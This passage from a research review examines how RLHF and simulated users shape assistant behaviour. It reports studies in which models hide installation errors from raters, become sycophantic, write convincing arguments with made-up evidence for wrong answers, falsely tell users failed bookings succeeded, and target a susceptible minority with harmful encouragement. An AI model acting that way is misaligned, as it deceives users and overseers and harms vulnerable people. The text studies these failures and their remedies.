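An unrealistic simulated user can be good enough if the assistant needs only one thing from it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. A simulated user had the full description of a photograph, gave the assistant a version with up to 15 details missing, and answered questions about the missing ones. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. With simulated users, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%.

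The improvement also held with real people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph with either the trained or the untrained assistant. With the trained assistant, their images came closer to the original, although they answered fewer questions (2.8 per round rather than 4.9) and finished sooner. A second assistant, trained on simulated users who might stop answering at any time, did slightly worse than the first even when tested with such users.

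Two features of the task probably helped. The simulated user only had to answer factual questions correctly, which language models do well, and the reward counted recovered facts, so the assistant couldn't raise it by pleasing an agreeable user. The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they knew what they wanted. Pranav M R and colleagues note that people often delegate tasks when their preferences are still uncertain or changing, a situation the study doesn't cover.

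### What a single session misses

All of these human studies are short. Suh and colleagues' participants compared two drafts at a time, and the study ended before anyone could have published the blog post or sent the personal statement. Zhou and colleagues' participants only played the role of airline customers. Someone who might really miss a flight would probably check the agent's work more carefully and get angrier.

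People may also prefer model behavior in a first session that doesn't serve them well later. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, in a session that took 52 minutes on average. They preferred the two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the earlier ratings. Those models were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers warn that these traits may be harmful in the long run, which the study was too short to test.

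Simulated users can't yet show whether an assistant leaves people better off. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. It ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did overall, but it agreed with individuals' judgments far less than the individuals agreed with themselves. It also talked about different topics than the participants did and reacted differently from them as conversations went on. To measure the effect on people's lives, researchers would have to follow real users for months and compare them with people who had no assistant.

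## Models trained on the approval of fallible raters

Developers can use simulated users instead of asking people, but chat models usually also train on real people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate program called a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF also relies on a model of the human rater, which usually treats each choice as a noisy but unbiased report of which answer is better.

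### How choices become a reward

The standard formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Training uses the formula in reverse: if raters choose A 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher.

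*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that if the formula is right, enough comparisons determine which policy is best. But the formula makes strong assumptions about the rater. The rater has to see everything relevant, including what an assistant did in the background. Their mistakes have to be random, so that a better answer still wins more often than a worse one. The model also must not be able to change the rater, for example by persuading them to adopt a different idea of a good answer.

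### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues drop the first assumption. In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user, and can then try to install a second package. The package adds 10 points if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails, with equal probability. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can either record errors there or hide them. If it hides a failure, the user loses 1 more point.

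An assistant that hides a failure leaves the same log as one that stopped after the driver. Suppose the rater thinks the two are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the rater values this log at the average, −2. The rater values an honest log of a failure at its true value, −4.

| Assistant's plan after installing the driver | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
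|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try the package and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the package and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the plan that looks best, so the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy is deceptively inflating if it looks better to the rater than a truly optimal policy does and the rater overestimates it by more on average. In this example, the average overestimate is 1.5 points for hiding errors and zero for logging them.

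The other effect is overjustification, in which a policy makes raters underestimate it less but achieves less true value. Suppose the package works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best plan is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but this rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values trying the package and logging the likely failure at −2.5, so RLHF selects that plan. The assistant tries the package only to show that it isn't hiding a failure, and the user would have been better off with no assistant.

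Lang and colleagues prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal by the rater's judgment but not truly optimal must show at least one of these effects relative to any truly optimal policy that RLHF rejects. The theorem doesn't limit how large the loss is, but a wary rater can prevent some of it. In the first example, hiding errors stops improving the agent's rating once the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

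### Why the failure is adversarial

In Emmons and colleagues' assistance game, an assistant with a similar installation job turned logging on because its reward was what the user actually gained. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistants also trained on the right reward, so even an assistant with a bad model of the builder lost points for every misplaced block. In RLHF, however, the model of the person determines the reward.

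A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus whatever the rater overestimates, minus whatever they underestimate. Hiding errors lowers true value by 0.5 points but raises overestimation by 1.5 points, so its reward is 1 point higher. The failure counts as adversarial because training rewards a point of overestimation as much as a point of real improvement, and overestimation is often easier to produce. The optimizer's curse also favors options with overestimated values, but it can arise from chance alone. The rater's errors here are systematic, so more ratings won't average them out.

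The best-studied systematic error is a preference for agreement. A model is sycophantic if it endorses what the user believes or wants when it should correct or question it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how a bias among raters grows during training. RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving far from its original behavior, much as piKL penalizes a Diplomacy agent for moving far from human play. The ideal result has the same form as piKL's. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k · r) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and k sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original.

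Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives agreement a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power k, where k is how strongly training optimizes for reward. A model that originally agreed 20% of the time agrees 27% of the time at k = 1, 65% at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10.

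The same formula means that training reduces sycophancy wherever raters favor corrections. To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them all with public reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favored it and fell on the others.

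Other evidence suggests that raters' bias toward agreement is weaker than many accounts of sycophancy assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the two answers were most often tied in agreeableness. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

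The exceptions depended on who was rating and how. When users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters, raters favored agreeable answers by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values, raters favored less agreeable answers by 2.3 points. A model may also overgeneralize from accurate ratings. If most users in the data are right, raters are usually correct to reward agreement, but the model may then also agree with users who are wrong.

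### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had 10 minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

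For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They rewarded a program if it passed two simple tests, which roughly matched how the students checked programs. The table's last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
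|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found their made-up evidence more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

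The time limits make these figures hard to generalize. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had only three minutes and used all of them. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain the increase in errors. Still, people with time to check the passage might have resisted the new arguments. Wen and colleagues did not test this.

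Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code for the question task and found that the reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The program also cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the answering model lacked the information to find the right answer. Training could therefore make its answers more convincing but not more accurate.

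When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened passages again, accuracy barely improved but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something else in the setup. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems had been cut short, but did not retrain the programming model.

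Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real raters don't have time to check long sources either. That is a fair description of some rating work, and it is also the situation Lang and colleagues analyze. The human evaluators did have the passages, so the experiment suggests that a model trained against a judge without the source can mislead hurried people who have it. It provides little evidence about training in which the judge can check the answer.

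### Users the model can tell apart

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it may have a lot about a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about a risky choice or raised political questions.

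The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most conversations. Within a few rounds of training on feedback, it was encouraging users' harmful wishes and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it often told the user that it had succeeded. The users couldn't see the failure, so they rated the false report higher than the truth.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the trained model gave it to those users and treated everyone else appropriately. It identified the 2% from cues in their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

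Training can reward harmful encouragement even when only a small group of users responds well to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises their approval from 40% to 90%. Average approval across all users then rises by only 1 percentage point, but a model that can tell users apart can get that gain without losing approval from the others. An average over all users would also hide the harm. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

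Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it started to discourage people from booking.

The simulated users probably exaggerate the effect. Williams and colleagues call their advice setting unrealistic, and they chose all four settings because they expected trouble there. Real feedback is also sparser and noisier, so 2% of users might have less influence on training. The experiments show what a model can learn if some users reward harmful behavior, but not how many users do. The researchers did not test real people, partly because it could have been unethical.

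### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on feedback from real users. The updated model was too flattering, and it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. By April 27 it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

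The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' positive response. But the user trial measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded, so it couldn't show whether users were approving of the wrong things.

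This case shows that the problem can reach a very widely used product despite several layers of review. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each. OpenAI also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

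### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement with the user's claim. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Some Claude models were close to zero, so current training methods don't inevitably produce sycophancy, but it persists in other models.

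The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%). Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, including by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

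This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that the models learned it from user feedback. The users and their profiles were artificial, and the messages were designed to cause trouble, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

### Correcting the reward

Developers can try to subtract the raters' bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic than it was. In the example with the 60% preference, the penalty is 0.41 points, which cancels the bias and leaves the model agreeing 20% of the time. They haven't tested this penalty, which requires a program that detects agreement with false beliefs. The model could then learn to exploit that program's mistakes instead of the raters'.

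*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes earlier methods that reduced sycophancy in tests. One trains the model on artificial questions that separate facts from the user's opinion. Another detects signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity and adjusts the reward accordingly. The paper's own method retrains only the model's internal features related to sycophancy.

Another option is to replace human raters with AI judges, but the judges' instructions can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, the researchers then trained one version of a small model with rules that promoted the value and another with rules that promoted its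 opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

The difference grew with optimization, as one would expect from an adversarial failure. But it was small, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

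### Better-informed judges and later outcomes

Giving judges more information addresses the cause more directly. Chandna and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to be right when it and the judge both see the whole passage. When judges can't see everything, Lang and colleagues suggest letting them question the model, or combining cheap ratings with some from people who have seen all of the model's work.

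They also tried correcting the reward model's assumptions about what raters see and believe. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulated tests, while ordinary RLHF led to it in none. The correction failed in the first installation example, where the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation is worth the same to the user, and produces the same log, whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure. Ratings of that log give only an average value for the two cases, so the reward model can score success with error hiding too high and success without it too low.

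Users could also rate the model later, once they have seen the outcome. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation will learn at the airport that there is no booking, and a rating collected after that would no longer reward the lie. But waiting doesn't help if the model's advice also changes what the user will later approve of. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, some of the feedback came after the user had acted, but the simulation gave users who took the harmful action a good experience at first, so the model learned to encourage it. Feedback from months later might have been very different. The longest experiments covered only ten steps of conversation, however, and training at that length was too unstable to show whether taking more steps into account makes manipulation better or worse.
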